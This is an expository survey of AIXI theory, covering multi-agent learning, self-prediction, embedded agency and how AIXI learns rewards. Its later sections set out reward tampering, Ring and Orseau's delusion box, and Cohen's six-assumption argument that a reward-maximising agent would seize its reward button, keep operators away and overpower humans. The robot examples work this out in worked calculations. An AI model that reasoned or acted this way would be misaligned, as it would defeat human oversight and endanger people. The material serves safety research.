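Even with a grain of truth, the agents may play badly if they don't know the game. Suppose the first player in matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always chooses heads. They match two times out of three, so the first player averages 2/3 per round and the second 1/3. Both could do better, but Leike and colleagues show that under some dogmatic priors each player expects endless punishment for deviating, so neither ever does. If the players use Thompson sampling instead, the probability that each is playing within epsilon of its best response approaches one. This holds in every computable game, even if the players don't know at first that they have opponents.

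In 2025, Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor extended these results in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. The earlier paper had stated that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to reflective agents in known games, but had not constructed the beliefs that the theorem requires. The new paper constructs a mixture that gives weight to every strategy in the set and is itself in the set. Players who start with this belief about each opponent end up close to a Nash equilibrium in any computable repeated game, without needing to know that the others reason the same way. In matching pennies, their play approaches fair coin flips, although maximising expected reward alone doesn't require any player to randomise.

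These results assume that all the players consult the same oracle, which Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor admit is hard to justify. A game can have several equilibria. For example, when two cars meet on a narrow road, both drivers can keep left or both can keep right. For each equilibrium, some oracle makes both drivers follow it, so the choice of oracle solves their coordination problem before they meet. The four researchers suggest that a shared oracle might reasonably model people from the same culture, or the parts of one mind. The assumption is much easier to accept when a single agent uses the oracle to reason about itself and its world.

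### Planning without assuming control

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, introduced Self-AIXI, which drops AIXI's assumption that it will choose the best action at every future step. They were interested in programs such as MuZero, which search ahead for good moves and also train a network to predict the moves that the search will choose. Self-AIXI takes this idea to the extreme by replacing almost all planning with predictions of its own behaviour:

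$$a_t := \arg\max_{a} Q_\xi^{\zeta}(h, a)$$

Here ξ is a mixture of environments, as in AIXI, and ζ is a mixture of policies. The agent updates ζ by observing its own past actions. $Q_\xi^{\zeta}(h, a)$ is the reward the agent expects if it takes action *a* now and then behaves as ζ predicts. This formula maximizes only over the next action, while AIXI's also maximizes over later actions.

Self-AIXI can still learn to act with foresight. Its next action is always at least as good as what it predicts it would otherwise do. Once it has learned to predict these improved actions, planning one step ahead of them amounts to planning two steps ahead, and so on. Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected reward converges to AIXI's under two conditions, one of which is that its policy mixture gives some weight to its actual policy. They left finding a suitable set of policies to future work,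 and Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor later provided one using a reflective oracle. In small experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI did better than an approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

The other condition, which limits how much worse the agent's predicted behaviour may be after an action it wouldn't normally take, is more doubtful. Catt and colleagues expect it to hold except in exotic cases. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, replies that the condition practically assumes the conclusion, and gives an example in which it fails. An agent on an island wants to reach another. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose reaching the other island is worth 1, staying put 0.5 and drowning 0. AIXI jumps in because it knows it will then choose to swim. If Self-AIXI thinks it has only a 40 per cent chance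 of swimming, it values jumping at 0.4, so it stays on the island and never discovers that it would have swum.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* reports that a version of this condition fails for agents that predict with Solomonoff mixtures. Kim and Lee's version of Self-AIXI, which occasionally takes random actions, doesn't need the condition.

An agent that doesn't assume it will follow its own plans also has an advantage. Suppose a robot is cleaning up after a nuclear accident, and radiation in some rooms flips bits in its processor and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn from its record that it misbehaves in those rooms and stay out of them. This only works if the agent keeps its record, so self-prediction alone wouldn't save a robot from a button that erases its memory.

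Wyeth proposes an agent that predicts its actions and percepts together, as joint AIXI does, plans one step ahead, as Self-AIXI does, and uses a reflective oracle. With the oracle, it makes little difference whether the agent starts with one model of the whole history or with separate models of itself and its environment, because each version assigns every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other assigns it. The agent can therefore learn whether it is separate from the world, even if it starts out with the wrong belief.

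It is hard to give the agent enough trust in itself to jump into the water, but not so much that it ignores the radiation. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent would act almost optimally if it began with a strong enough belief that it would keep choosing by the same rule. Such an agent could still learn about radiation. Wyeth has since marked the proof as broken and doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

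### One hypothesis for agent and world

Alexander Meulemans and his colleagues built a full theory of learning and cooperation around the same idea. Each hypothesis is a "universe", a program that prints both the agent's actions and its percepts, so it describes how the agent learns as well as its surroundings, including any other agents.

To satisfy the grain-of-truth condition, the hypothesis class must contain every computable universe and every universe in which agents that use the class interact with a computable environment. The class that Solomonoff's predictor uses is too small, for the same reason that AIXI's is. Meulemans and his colleagues give two classes that satisfy the condition, one of which relies on a reflective oracle. The other relies on a new oracle, the reflective universal inductor, which answers queries about the predictions of a particular universal mixture whose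 programs can query the same oracle.

The new oracle stays closer to Solomonoff's method, because a program that never produces output adds nothing to the prediction, whereas with a reflective oracle it may add an arbitrary amount. But all agents that use the new oracle must share the same prior. They can also ask only a limited number of questions before each action, so they can't plan over an infinite horizon. With either oracle, an agent's predictions about its own history converge to the truth, even when that history depends on other agents who are trying to predict it.

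These agents treat their own choices as evidence about similar agents. Suppose an agent plays a game once against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both refuse. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. If the agent treats the copy's choice as independent of its own, refusing is always better by 1. But if it expects the copy to match its choice with probability *q*, cooperating is worth 2*q* and refusing is worth *q* + 3(1 − *q*), or 3 − 2*q*. Cooperating is then better whenever *q* is above 3/4.

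A preference for short programs makes this kind of similarity likely from the start. If it takes 1,000 bits to describe an agent, it takes little more than that to describe two copies of it, but about 2,000 bits to describe two unrelated agents of that size. Meulemans and his colleagues proved that the universal prior always contains some connection between the agent's policy and its environment.

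Supporters of causal decision theory reject this reasoning because the agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's choice. But the evidential answer is hard to dismiss for exact copies in identical situations, since they must make the same choice. It is less convincing when the agents are only partly similar, or when an action is merely a symptom of something bad, as with the robot that avoids going left.

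The agent also faces a technical problem because, as it learns to predict itself, it may become almost certain that it will cooperate. Its beliefs about what would happen if it refused then depend on hypotheses that its experience has hardly tested. Wyeth raises a similar question about an agent that reads its own source code. The agent assigns every finite history a probability above zero, so the formula never divides by zero, but nobody has worked out what the agent would come to believe.

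Agents that predict each other accurately may still fail to cooperate or do well. Meulemans and his colleagues proved that in the theory's general setting, where agents may be uncertain about the rewards, any set of deterministic policies is an equilibrium for some set of beliefs. Each agent may predict everything that happens and still have a dogmatic belief that keeps it from deviating. The researchers leave it to future work to add enough exploration to correct such beliefs.

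### The agent as bits on the world's tape

All these versions of AIXI keep a history divided into actions and percepts, and the designer still has to say what counts as each. None includes the bridge hypothesis the MIRI critics asked for, a rule for which physical events count as the agent's observations.

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went further in 2012 with a series of models in which the agent is increasingly part of the world's computation. In the most extreme model, the agent is only bits on the tape of the machine that computes the world. The world's rules can change these bits like any others, so damage, upgrades and death need no special treatment.

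Wyeth and Hutter agree that this model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they aren't convinced that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. AIXI's theorems are about an agent that receives percepts, remembers them and chooses actions. If the world can rewrite the agent at any moment, knowing its initial bits may help very little in predicting what it will do later. The model describes the agent's situation more realistically than AIXI does, but offers much less guidance on how to design an agent.

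Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism, from 2021, departs further from AIXI's framework. It belongs to a research programme that, according to Wyeth, handles unfinished computations without assigning probabilities to their results and seeks algorithms with provable guarantees. Wyeth finds this programme more promising than the main alternative, updateless decision theory, whose best current proposals take exponential time to run.

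### Limited computing power and self-improvement

Wyeth and Hutter consider the assumption of unlimited computing power reflective AIXI's most serious limitation, and say it leaves unclear how the agent would treat self-improvement. Like exact AIXI, reflective AIXI has no use for faster hardware or more efficient code. The theory therefore can't explain when a real machine should spend time improving itself, or how it could check that the new version would be better.

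Wyeth once hoped to extend AIXI's theory to agents with limited computing power, but has given up on doing this directly. AIXI would never need a calculator or scratch paper, so its theory offers little insight into using them well. Wyeth also considered an AIXI that sends a few bits of advice to a weaker reasoner, but concluded that AIXI is too powerful for this to teach much about limited reasoning. Studying a limited agent as its computing power grows without end is not enough either, because the result may depend on whether the agent's power grows faster than that of the world around it.

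A complete theory would have to identify something like the best program for any given physical machine, and doing that would nearly solve the problem of building AI. Wyeth thinks research on approximations of AIXI may still make progress, since those programs have to run on real computers.

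## How AIXI learns what is rewarded

AIXI is designed to collect reward, but its definition contains no reward function, the rule that determines how much reward each situation brings. It therefore has to learn what brings reward. Hutter presented the theory in 2000 as a solution to the problem of "unknown goal and environment", because designers seldom know either in advance.

### Reward as part of the percept

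Legg and Hutter considered building the goal into the agent, but this would limit each agent to one goal. Explaining the goal in words would require an agent that already understands language. They settled on a signal with the simplest possible meaning, a number that shows how good the agent's current situation is.

AIXI receives the reward as a number in every percept, along with the observation. In Leike and Hutter's definition, an environment assigns a probability to each complete percept, so every program that AIXI considers must predict the rewards as well as the observations. A hypothesis about the environment is therefore also a hypothesis about what brings reward. If a deterministic program predicts every camera image correctly but gets one reward wrong, AIXI rejects it.

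Genewein and colleagues describe an environment as a combination of dynamics, which determine how the world changes and what the agent sees, and a reward function. AIXI starts uncertain about both and learns both through the same Bayesian update. Simpler reward functions start with exponentially more weight, just as simpler dynamics do. AIXI's formula has no separate terms for dynamics and reward, so one program can use the same calculations for both. For example, a program that tracks a chess game to predict the camera image needs few extra bits to work out who has won and print the reward.

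Other planners receive their reward function from the designer. *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (2024) describes an AI agent that encourages a person to reach a goal. The agent is rewarded when the person reaches the goal, and penalized when the person gives up and each time it intervenes. It knows these rules from the start and has to learn only how the person responds. In the same job, AIXI would also have to learn that its reward rises when the person reaches the goal.

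### A fixed goal with learned content

The only part of AIXI's goal that its designer fixes is the quantity to maximise, the discounted sum of the rewards in its percepts. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, treat this sum as one possible way to assign a value to a sequence of percepts. To evaluate an imagined future, AIXI just adds up the discounted rewards in it. It needs no definition of a chess win or a tidy room. It learns from experience which situations produce reward.

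Legg and Hutter compare this to training an animal. In a narrow sense, a dog's goal is always to get more treats, but in a broader sense the goal is flexible, because the trainer chooses which trick earns one.

AIXI has a goal, which is to maximize reward, but no built-in values. Suppose an operator rewards a robot controlled by AIXI for tidy rooms for ten years, and then her successor rewards it for untidy ones. AIXI will start making a mess once it has enough evidence that the rule has changed. A robot with a built-in preference for tidy rooms would keep tidying. Hutter wanted rewards to come from the environment because it would include people, and he wanted them to decide what was good or bad for the agent.

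### The button and the operator's approval

Suppose AIXI controls a laboratory robot. When the operator approves of its work, she presses a button, and the robot receives a reward of 1. Two programs fit everything that has happened so far and differ only in what triggers the reward. In H1, which is 200 bits long, the trigger is the button press, and in H2, which is 210 bits long, it is the operator's approval. Real programs would be far longer, but only the difference in length matters here.

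The odds between the programs after a history *h* are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the percepts in *h*:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid h)}{P(H_2 \mid h)} = \frac{2^{-200}}{2^{-210}} \times \frac{P(h \mid H_1)}{P(h \mid H_2)} = 1{,}024 \times 1$$

As long as every press coincides with approval, both programs make the same predictions and the last ratio stays at 1. The odds therefore remain 1,024 to 1 in favour of H1, even after a million rewards. These rewards may rule out other hypotheses, such as a reward for every third job, but they provide no evidence about whether reward depends on the button or the approval.

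Then a visitor leans on the button while the robot is doing something the operator dislikes. H1 predicts a reward of 1, and H2 predicts 0. AIXI rejects whichever program is wrong, even if it is H1, which was earlier favored by odds of 1,024 to 1. Approval without a press would separate the programs just as well, for instance if the operator praised the robot while her hands were full.

With a less reliable signal, AIXI would need more than one such case. If each program gives its rule a 1 per cent chance of failing each time, one case that favours H2 divides the odds against it by 99, from 1,024:1 to about 10:1. A second case brings them to about 1:10.

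A longer version of a refuted rule can still fit the history. If the visitor's weight on the button did bring a reward, the rule "approval, or a visitor leaning on the button" would fit. If the exception adds 15 bits, this program is 225 bits long, and the odds against it are about 34 million to 1. Experience therefore never leaves AIXI with only one possible rule, but it can make the alternatives so improbable that they rarely affect its choices.

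### When AIXI would run the test itself

AIXI can also create a situation in which the two programs predict different rewards, if it expects to gain more reward from learning which is right than it loses by running the test. Suppose the operator will watch the robot wherever it works, but the button is fixed to her desk. Work near the desk brings a reward of 1 per cycle under both programs. In a workshop next door, she could approve of the work but couldn't reach the button. The robot could do twice as much there, so it would receive 2 per cycle if H2 is true and 0 if H1 is true.

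One cycle in the workshop would show which program is right. If H1 is true, the robot loses 1 and goes back to the desk. If H2 is true, it gains 1 in that cycle and in every later cycle. H2 has a probability of 1 in 1,025, so with *N* cycles left, the expected gain is *N*/1,025 and the expected loss is 1,024/1,025. The test is worthwhile only if the robot has more than 1,024 cycles left.

The discount factor can therefore determine whether AIXI ever finds out. With a factor of 0.99 per cycle, AIXI has a horizon of about 100 cycles and stays near the desk. With a factor of 0.9999, the horizon is about 10,000 cycles and AIXI tries the workshop immediately. If H2 were 20 bits longer than H1, the test would require a horizon of about a million cycles.

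If the robot could do no more work in the workshop than near the desk, AIXI would never have a reason to sacrifice reward on the test. It would receive a reward of 1 per cycle near the desk under either program, so the result couldn't improve its choices. AIXI investigates what the operator wants only when it expects the answer to increase its reward. With a dogmatic prior, it may expect such severe punishment for leaving the desk that it never runs a useful test.

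### What the speed of learning depends on

A complex reward rule generally takes longer to learn. The limit on a predictor's wrong guesses grows in proportion to program length, but an agent's errors can grow much faster. In Hutter's "OnlyOne" example, an agent must find the one action that brings a reward of 1, while every other action brings 0. If each action is a string of 20 bits and the right one follows no pattern, the agent may have to try about a million actions. Each failure rules out only one action, and each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. Hutter doesn't count this against AIXI, because no other unbiased agent could do better.

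An agent learns more from a failure when it has only two actions to choose from. Hutter considered a version of AIXI that looks one step ahead and earns a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly. A reward of 0 reveals the right bit as clearly as a reward of 1 does, so this agent gets the same information as Solomonoff's predictor. Yet in 2003 he could prove only that it makes at most about 2<sup>*K*</sup> errors, where *K* is the complexity of the sequence. He strongly suspected a limit proportional to *K* but said he had only weak arguments for it.

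The agent also learns faster when its rewards vary. A reward of either 0 or 1 carries at most one bit of information, and it carries the full bit only when both values are equally likely. At that rate, conveying a 200-bit rule through rewards alone takes at least about 200 cycles. If only one cycle in a hundred has a reward of 1, the average reward carries about 0.08 bits, and the same rule takes about 2,500 cycles. Hutter therefore advises trainers to reward roughly the better half of the agent's actions and to raise their standards as it improves.

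Chess has sparse rewards if the agent learns only at the end of each game whether it has won. Hutter expects AIXI to make many illegal moves at first. If each one loses the game immediately, AIXI should soon learn which moves are legal. It should then learn to avoid losing positions and to prolong the games it loses, even before it has ever won. Eventually it may win by luck, or guess that the game is symmetrical and that checkmating the opponent brings reward. Once it knows the complete rules, Hutter expects it to beat every grandmaster. His argument is informal, and he concedes that learning this way would probably be too slow in practice.

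A trainer can speed this up by showing the agent examples of good games, even though AIXI's definition doesn't mention teaching. AIXI looks for short programs that predict its observations, so after enough examples its leading programs will already contain a description of good play. It then only has to learn from rewards that it should make similar moves. If good play takes 10,000 bits to describe and the instruction to imitate it takes 50, the rewards have to supply about 50 bits instead of all 10,000.

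The agent must also try the relevant actions. *The New AI* describes a result that AIXI's predictions converge to the true probabilities, given its earlier inputs and actions. But Hutter points out that to choose well, an agent also needs accurate predictions for the actions it doesn't take. In one of his examples, an agent tries to please a person by showing them paintings. Suppose there are two paintings, each with a fixed rating that is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the first earns 3. The second has an expected rating of 2.5, so an agent that cares only about the next rating will show the first painting forever. An agent that looks further ahead will try the second if it has more than three showings left, because there is a one in four chance that the second painting will earn 4 every time.

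Exploration can take a long time to raise an agent's total reward. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that soon settles for a reward of 0.9 per cycle with one that explores for 80 cycles, averaging 0.2, and then gets 1 per cycle. After 100 cycles, the first agent has a total of about 90 and the second has 36. The second catches up after 640 cycles.

### Rules that no data can separate

The robot can distinguish the button from the operator's approval because some events would bring a reward under one program but not the other. Other pairs of programs may predict the same percepts whatever the robot does. For example, in one program the operator might press the button because she likes a tidy laboratory, and in another because her employer pays her to reward tidiness. If her motive makes no difference to anything the robot could observe, the robot cannot learn from experience which program is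 right.

Leike and Hutter define an environment solely by the probabilities it gives to percepts, so these two programs describe the same environment. AIXI loses no reward by failing to distinguish them, because every policy has the same value under both. The limit matters only to a designer who wants the robot to learn the operator's motives for their own sake. That designer would have to make the motives affect some percept the robot could receive.

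### One agent for many tasks

Learning the reward rule from experience lets designers give the same agent very different tasks, including ones they can't write down. No programmer could fully specify which paintings someone likes without something like a scan of their brain, but the person can easily rate each painting. A learned goal also makes an agent adaptable. Legg and Hutter note that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a strong player, while IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

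The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis states that we can describe every goal as maximising the expected total of a reward signal. According to *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, AIXI's reward signal can encode essentially arbitrary tasks, but the formal results about which preferences such a signal can represent typically assume that the current state of the world contains everything relevant. AIXI doesn't make this assumption, so those results don't show that a reward signal could express every goal we might usefully give it.

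Critics also object that AIXI's definition is simple only because it leaves the hardest part to someone else. A person who rewards the agent for good paintings has to judge them, so all the complexity of that judgment remains outside the agent. This is a fair objection to calling AIXI a complete design for a useful machine, but it is weaker against AIXI as a theory of learning, which is meant to apply whatever the reward rule is.

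### What animals start with

Hutter acknowledges that a robot can't start from nothing. It may work perfectly until its battery runs out, and by then it is too late to learn how to recharge it. Animals survive while they learn because they have reflexes, innate behaviour, internal rewards linked to the condition of their organs and, in many species, a protected childhood.

Some of these advantages would fit into AIXI's framework. Engineers could connect a battery gauge to the reward signal, so that the reward fell gradually as the charge ran down. The robot would have time to experiment before the battery was empty. Researchers have also studied internal rewards that aren't tied to a body's needs. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) describes curiosity-driven agents that earn reward for improving their model of the world. Any such reward would still reach AIXI as a number in its percept, and AIXI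 would have to learn what produces it.

AIXI would have to discover by trial and error that a charger raises its reward, whereas a newborn mammal doesn't have to learn that way that sucking brings milk. Hutter suggests supplying such knowledge in the first few percepts, in any format that a short program can interpret. He admits that if designers supply specialised algorithms this way, it would be "cheating" to say that AIXI was built without them.

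## Seeking reward without values of its own

The laboratory robot could eventually learn whether its reward depends on a button or on the operator's approval. If it depends on the button, a robot that values only reward has no reason to care whether the operator is pleased, and it could get more reward by putting a weight on the button.

Reward tampering means raising the reward signal by interfering with the process that produces it. An older name, wireheading, refers to 1950s experiments in which rats could press a lever to stimulate the reward circuits of their own brains. The rats pressed it repeatedly and stopped eating. Critics argue that AIXI would do much the same, so designers could not rely on it to keep working at any task they set.

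### Why AIXI would take over the button

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) argues that an AIXI-like agent that depends on people for its rewards has a motive to replace them with a mechanism that delivers them more reliably. The designers intend the rewards as an incentive to do a task, and the agent does the task only to get them.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, note that if a program can simulate the world, AIXI's hypotheses include one in which its reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. This hypothesis is true, so it will probably come to dominate AIXI's beliefs. If there is a way to control the key permanently, AIXI will find and use it. A more careful rule for pressing the key would not help, because any rule has to be carried out through some physical process.

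If a robot puts a weight on the button that raises its reward, the gain lasts only until someone removes the weight, as the operator surely would. A robot with a long future therefore gains more if it can also keep the operator, and anyone who might help her, away from the button. Cohen and colleagues consider this the correct behaviour for an agent that maximises reward. They therefore think AIXI can't be directed to arbitrary tasks, although Hutter and Legg had seen that flexibility as the main benefit of a learned goal.

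### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked whether agents with goals other than reward would also tamper with their own observations. They imagined a delusion box, a device between the world and the agent that can rewrite everything the agent observes. In each cycle, the agent takes an ordinary action and gives the box a program. The box runs this program on the world's latest output and passes the result to the agent. At first the box changes nothing, but the agent can program it to report the maximum reward of 1 in every cycle.

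Let *P* be the probability that the agent gives to having such a box, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects if it has the box but leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least *P* per cycle. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1 - P)$, even if the agent would always receive the maximum reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box no later than when

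$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

If honest work brings an average of 0.5, the agent uses the box once it is about 67 per cent sure that it has one. If honest work brings 0.9, it needs to be about 91 per cent sure.

Ring and Orseau compared four agents that plan in AIXI's way but value different things.

| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | the reward in each percept | sets the reward to 1 and leaves its other observations alone |
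| Goal-seeking | reaching a goal, defined by its observations, as soon as possible | shows itself observations that meet the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | predicting its next observation correctly | shows itself a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | ruling out as many environments as it can | avoids constant use, because made-up observations teach it nothing about the world |

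The goal-seeking agent will use the box even when the box is unlikely to work, because the goal loses half its value with each cycle of delay. If reaching the goal honestly takes 10 cycles and the box can fake the necessary observations in 3, the agent uses the box once the probability that it works exceeds 2<sup>−7</sup>, or 1 in 128. Replacing the reward signal with a goal therefore doesn't prevent this behavior if the goal depends only on what the agent observes.

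The reward-seeking agent can still observe the world accurately while it cheats, whereas the other two cheating agents have to replace their observations. In a second model, Ring and Orseau put the agent's program inside the world, where other things can change it. In the simple case they analysed, the only alternative program always sets the reward to 0, so the reward-seeking agent's best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to keep its own program intact. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might look for a safe place to use its box, by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

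They presented these results as "statements" supported by "arguments", since not all are rigorous theorems. They also assumed that the agent had already explored enough to find out about the box. AIXI might never explore that much, because it stops exploring once it expects no further benefit.

### From a button to a takeover in six assumptions

Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne addressed that gap in 2022, in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. Their argument covers any sufficiently advanced agent that plans over the long term towards a goal in an unknown environment. Cohen restated and defended the argument's six assumptions in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. The table shows which step of the argument each assumption supports and whether AIXI meets that assumption.

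| Assumption | Step it supports | Does AIXI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about its environment. | It considers that reward may come from the physical signal itself, as well as from the outcome its designers want. | Yes, if the world is computable |
| 2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts on them rationally. | It will test which hypothesis is true if the answer is worth the cost. | Yes, by the standards of its own prior |
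| 3. It has no large initial bias against the physical signal. | It doesn't dismiss that hypothesis without a test. | Depends on the reference machine and the history |
| 4. The test is possible and cheap under both hypotheses. | It runs the test. | Depends on the horizon and the surroundings |
| 5. With enough kinds of action available, a feat is probably possible unless some theoretical argument could rule it out. | Some plan would give it lasting control of the signal. | Depends on the available actions |
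| 6. It can beat a weaker opponent in any game that it is possible to win. | People can't stop it. | Plausible for exact AIXI, doubtful for weak approximations |

Cohen concludes that such an agent would cause everyone to die.

The robot can illustrate the third and fourth assumptions. Suppose it earns a reward of 0.8 per cycle for honest work, but could try putting a weight on the button instead. If the button triggers the reward, the robot will receive 1 per cycle from then on. If the operator's approval triggers it, the robot will receive nothing for one cycle and then go back to work. Suppose also that the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of approval being the trigger. With *N* cycles left, the robot has a 1 in 1,025 chance of gaining 0.2*N* and otherwise loses 0.8, so trying the weight is worthwhile if *N* is above 4,096. AIXI would therefore never try it with a horizon of 100 cycles, but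 would try it immediately with a horizon of 10,000.

If the odds favoured the button by the same amount, AIXI would put the weight on it even with only one cycle left. Cohen accepts that the bias may be reversed in artificial settings. For an agent that has only played chess, a short program may be enough to describe a world that consists of a chessboard, where winning brings reward. The alternative has to describe Earth, a computer that simulates chess and the memory cell that records the result. But Cohen expects agents that do useful work in the real world to need a detailed model of it anyway, so the alternative would add much less to the length of the program.

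He deliberately leaned towards optimism when he estimated how often the assumptions would fail in agents whose makers ignored the argument. His personal judgement was that there is a 40 per cent chance that the second fails for at least 40 per cent of such agents, but only a 5 per cent chance that the sixth fails for even 1 per cent of them. The example with the weight supports his view that the early steps require only a long horizon and a test that sacrifices little reward, not strange behaviour. The last two steps depend on what people can do to defend themselves, which AIXI's mathematics doesn't cover.

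Designers could break the second assumption on purpose. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent that judges each plan by its lowest value under any of the agent's plausible models. Putting a weight on the button is worth 1 per cycle under one model and 0 under the other, so the agent counts it as 0. Work is worth 0.8 under both, so the agent works. The designers have to make the agent pessimistic enough to keep considering the approval model, but this may also make it reject useful plans that have a low value under only one model.

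### What an agent outside its world can tamper with

AIXI can model interference with its own inputs, even though it treats itself as separate from its environment. The button, the operator and the cable to the computer are part of the environment, and the reward is a number that the environment sends. AIXI's hypothesis class includes a program that simulates the whole laboratory and copies the reward from one simulated keyboard. Ring and Orseau likewise treat the delusion box as a part of the environment that responds to half of each action.

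AIXI's separation from the world limits its tampering in two ways. The instruction to maximise the sum of rewards is part of its definition and doesn't appear in any of the programs it considers, so AIXI can't plan to change it. It also can't receive a reward outside the range its designer chose. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the most it can gain by tampering is the difference between 1 and what it would get without tampering.

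A machine that approximates AIXI might also destroy its own processor while trying to rewire the reward cable beside it, because its theory doesn't represent the processor as what chooses its actions. This flaw wouldn't make the machine safe, since it might already have harmed people to reach the cable.

### Whether capable agents have to want reward

Other critics of Cohen's argument doubt that a capable agent would aim at reward at all. People learn partly from reward signals in the brain, yet most don't try to maximise those signals. A monk may believe that a narcotic would feel better than any meditation and still refuse it, because he doesn't want to become someone who cares about narcotics. Similarly, a trained machine might learn to care about the tasks it was rewarded for.

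Cohen replies that an agent can't do some tasks well without deliberately pursuing reward. Suppose an agent plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to form theories about what produces the score, test them and act on the best one. An agent that has learned this method would at least consider using it elsewhere. He adds that people have innate drives as well as learned ones, so their indifference to their own reward signals is weak evidence about machines that learn only from reward. His critics answer that a player can study the score closely because she wants to win and still not want points gained by cheating.

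This dispute affects how much we can learn about other agents from AIXI, but not AIXI itself, which maximises reward by definition. If training gives a machine goals of its own, AIXI is a poor model of those goals, even if it is a good model of learning and planning. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that AIXI directly models only agents that maximise an external reward signal, and suggests that a broader range of utility functions might also describe human thinking better.

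### A tile that pays ten thousand trillion

John Aslanides, Leike and Hutter built AIXIjs, an open-source program for running small versions of AIXI and related agents. The agents occupy a grid of tiles. They can move in four directions or stand still, and observe only which neighbouring tiles are walls. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* describes the basic version, in which an agent gets a reward of −1 for walking over an empty tile and −10 for bumping into a wall. A dispenser tile gives a reward of 100 with a fixed probability. The best policy is to find the dispenser that gives rewards most often and stay there.

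The accompanying thesis, *AIXIjs* (2017), adds a tile that lets the agent modify its own sensors. After the agent visits it, the real reward in every percept is replaced by the largest whole number that the programming language handles safely, about 10<sup>16</sup>. That is about 100 trillion times the most a dispenser ever gives. An agent that maximises expected reward should therefore try the tile even if it assigns success a probability of only one in a trillion. The thesis uses the demonstration to illustrate its claim that wireheading is, almost by definition, the most rational choice for such an agent.

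The size of the reward determines the outcome, so the demonstration is weak evidence about anything else. It doesn't test whether an agent would work out the source of its reward in a complicated world, or whether it could overcome people who tried to stop it. A more informative experiment would keep the maximum reward at 100. If the best dispenser gave a reward three times in four, tampering would gain only 25 per cycle, and the agent's decision would depend on how likely it thought the tile was to work, how far away the tile was and how much time the agent had left.

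### Seeking knowledge instead of reward

Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for a general AI, since it was the only one of the four agents they considered that kept interacting with the real world. Orseau developed several versions, which plan as AIXI does but maximise a quantity derived from their own beliefs.

An entropy-seeking agent values surprise. If its mixture gave a percept probability ξ, the percept is worth −log<sub>2</sub> ξ bits, so a percept with probability 1/8 is worth 3 bits. An information-seeking agent values only the reduction in its uncertainty about which environment it is in. If four environments are equally likely, its uncertainty is 2 bits. A percept that rules out two of them leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so it is worth 1 bit.

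The two agents behave alike in a world without chance, but not in a noisy one. If a machine tosses a fair coin in every cycle, the entropy-seeking agent earns 1 bit per toss forever, even after it knows that the coin is fair. The machine could therefore distract it much as the delusion box distracts the others. The information-seeking agent stops gaining information once it knows how the machine works, so it moves on.

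Leike and Hutter report that these agents eventually learn their environment perfectly, unlike AIXI. When the agents have a finite horizon, the known upper bounds on how hard they are to compute are no higher than AIXI's.

Nobody can assign a task to an agent that seeks only knowledge. It would study a disease without any interest in curing the patient, and might learn more by letting the disease run its course. It also keeps looking for new information, which is dangerous in a world with fatal traps. Ring and Orseau expected it to become more cautious once its own program was at risk, because it can't learn after something has altered its program. The drive for knowledge has been more useful as a part of other agents, such as BayesExp.

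### Caring about the world behind the percepts

The goal-seeking agent used the delusion box because its goal depended on its observations. In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed defining the agent's utility function in terms of its internal model of the world instead. Suppose a robot wants a tidy room. It could hang a photograph of a tidy room in front of its camera, but its model would still contain the mess behind the photograph, so its utility would not increase.

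Hibbard took the idea from how people deal with drugs. Most people avoid addiction because they can foresee that it would change their motives in ways they now consider bad. His solution also requires the agent to know something about its environment beforehand.

This removes the motive for self-deception, provided the model is accurate and the designer can find the room in it. The second condition is very hard to meet with AIXI, because its beliefs are spread over infinitely many programs, which need not contain anything a person would recognise as a room. Cohen and colleagues make the same point about the models their agent learns, and treat those models as black boxes. A designer could require every hypothesis to describe the world in a fixed vocabulary of rooms, people and objects, but AIXI would then lose much of the generality that made it interesting.

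### Treating reward as evidence

Dewey's answer was to make the agent uncertain about what it should value. His value learner considers many possible utility functions and uses its history *h* to judge which is the right one. It then values a history by the average

$$\sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

where $P(U \mid h)$ is the probability that *U* is the right utility function, given everything in *h*. Such an agent can in principle learn to satisfy any preferences, as long as its designers specify what counts as evidence about them.

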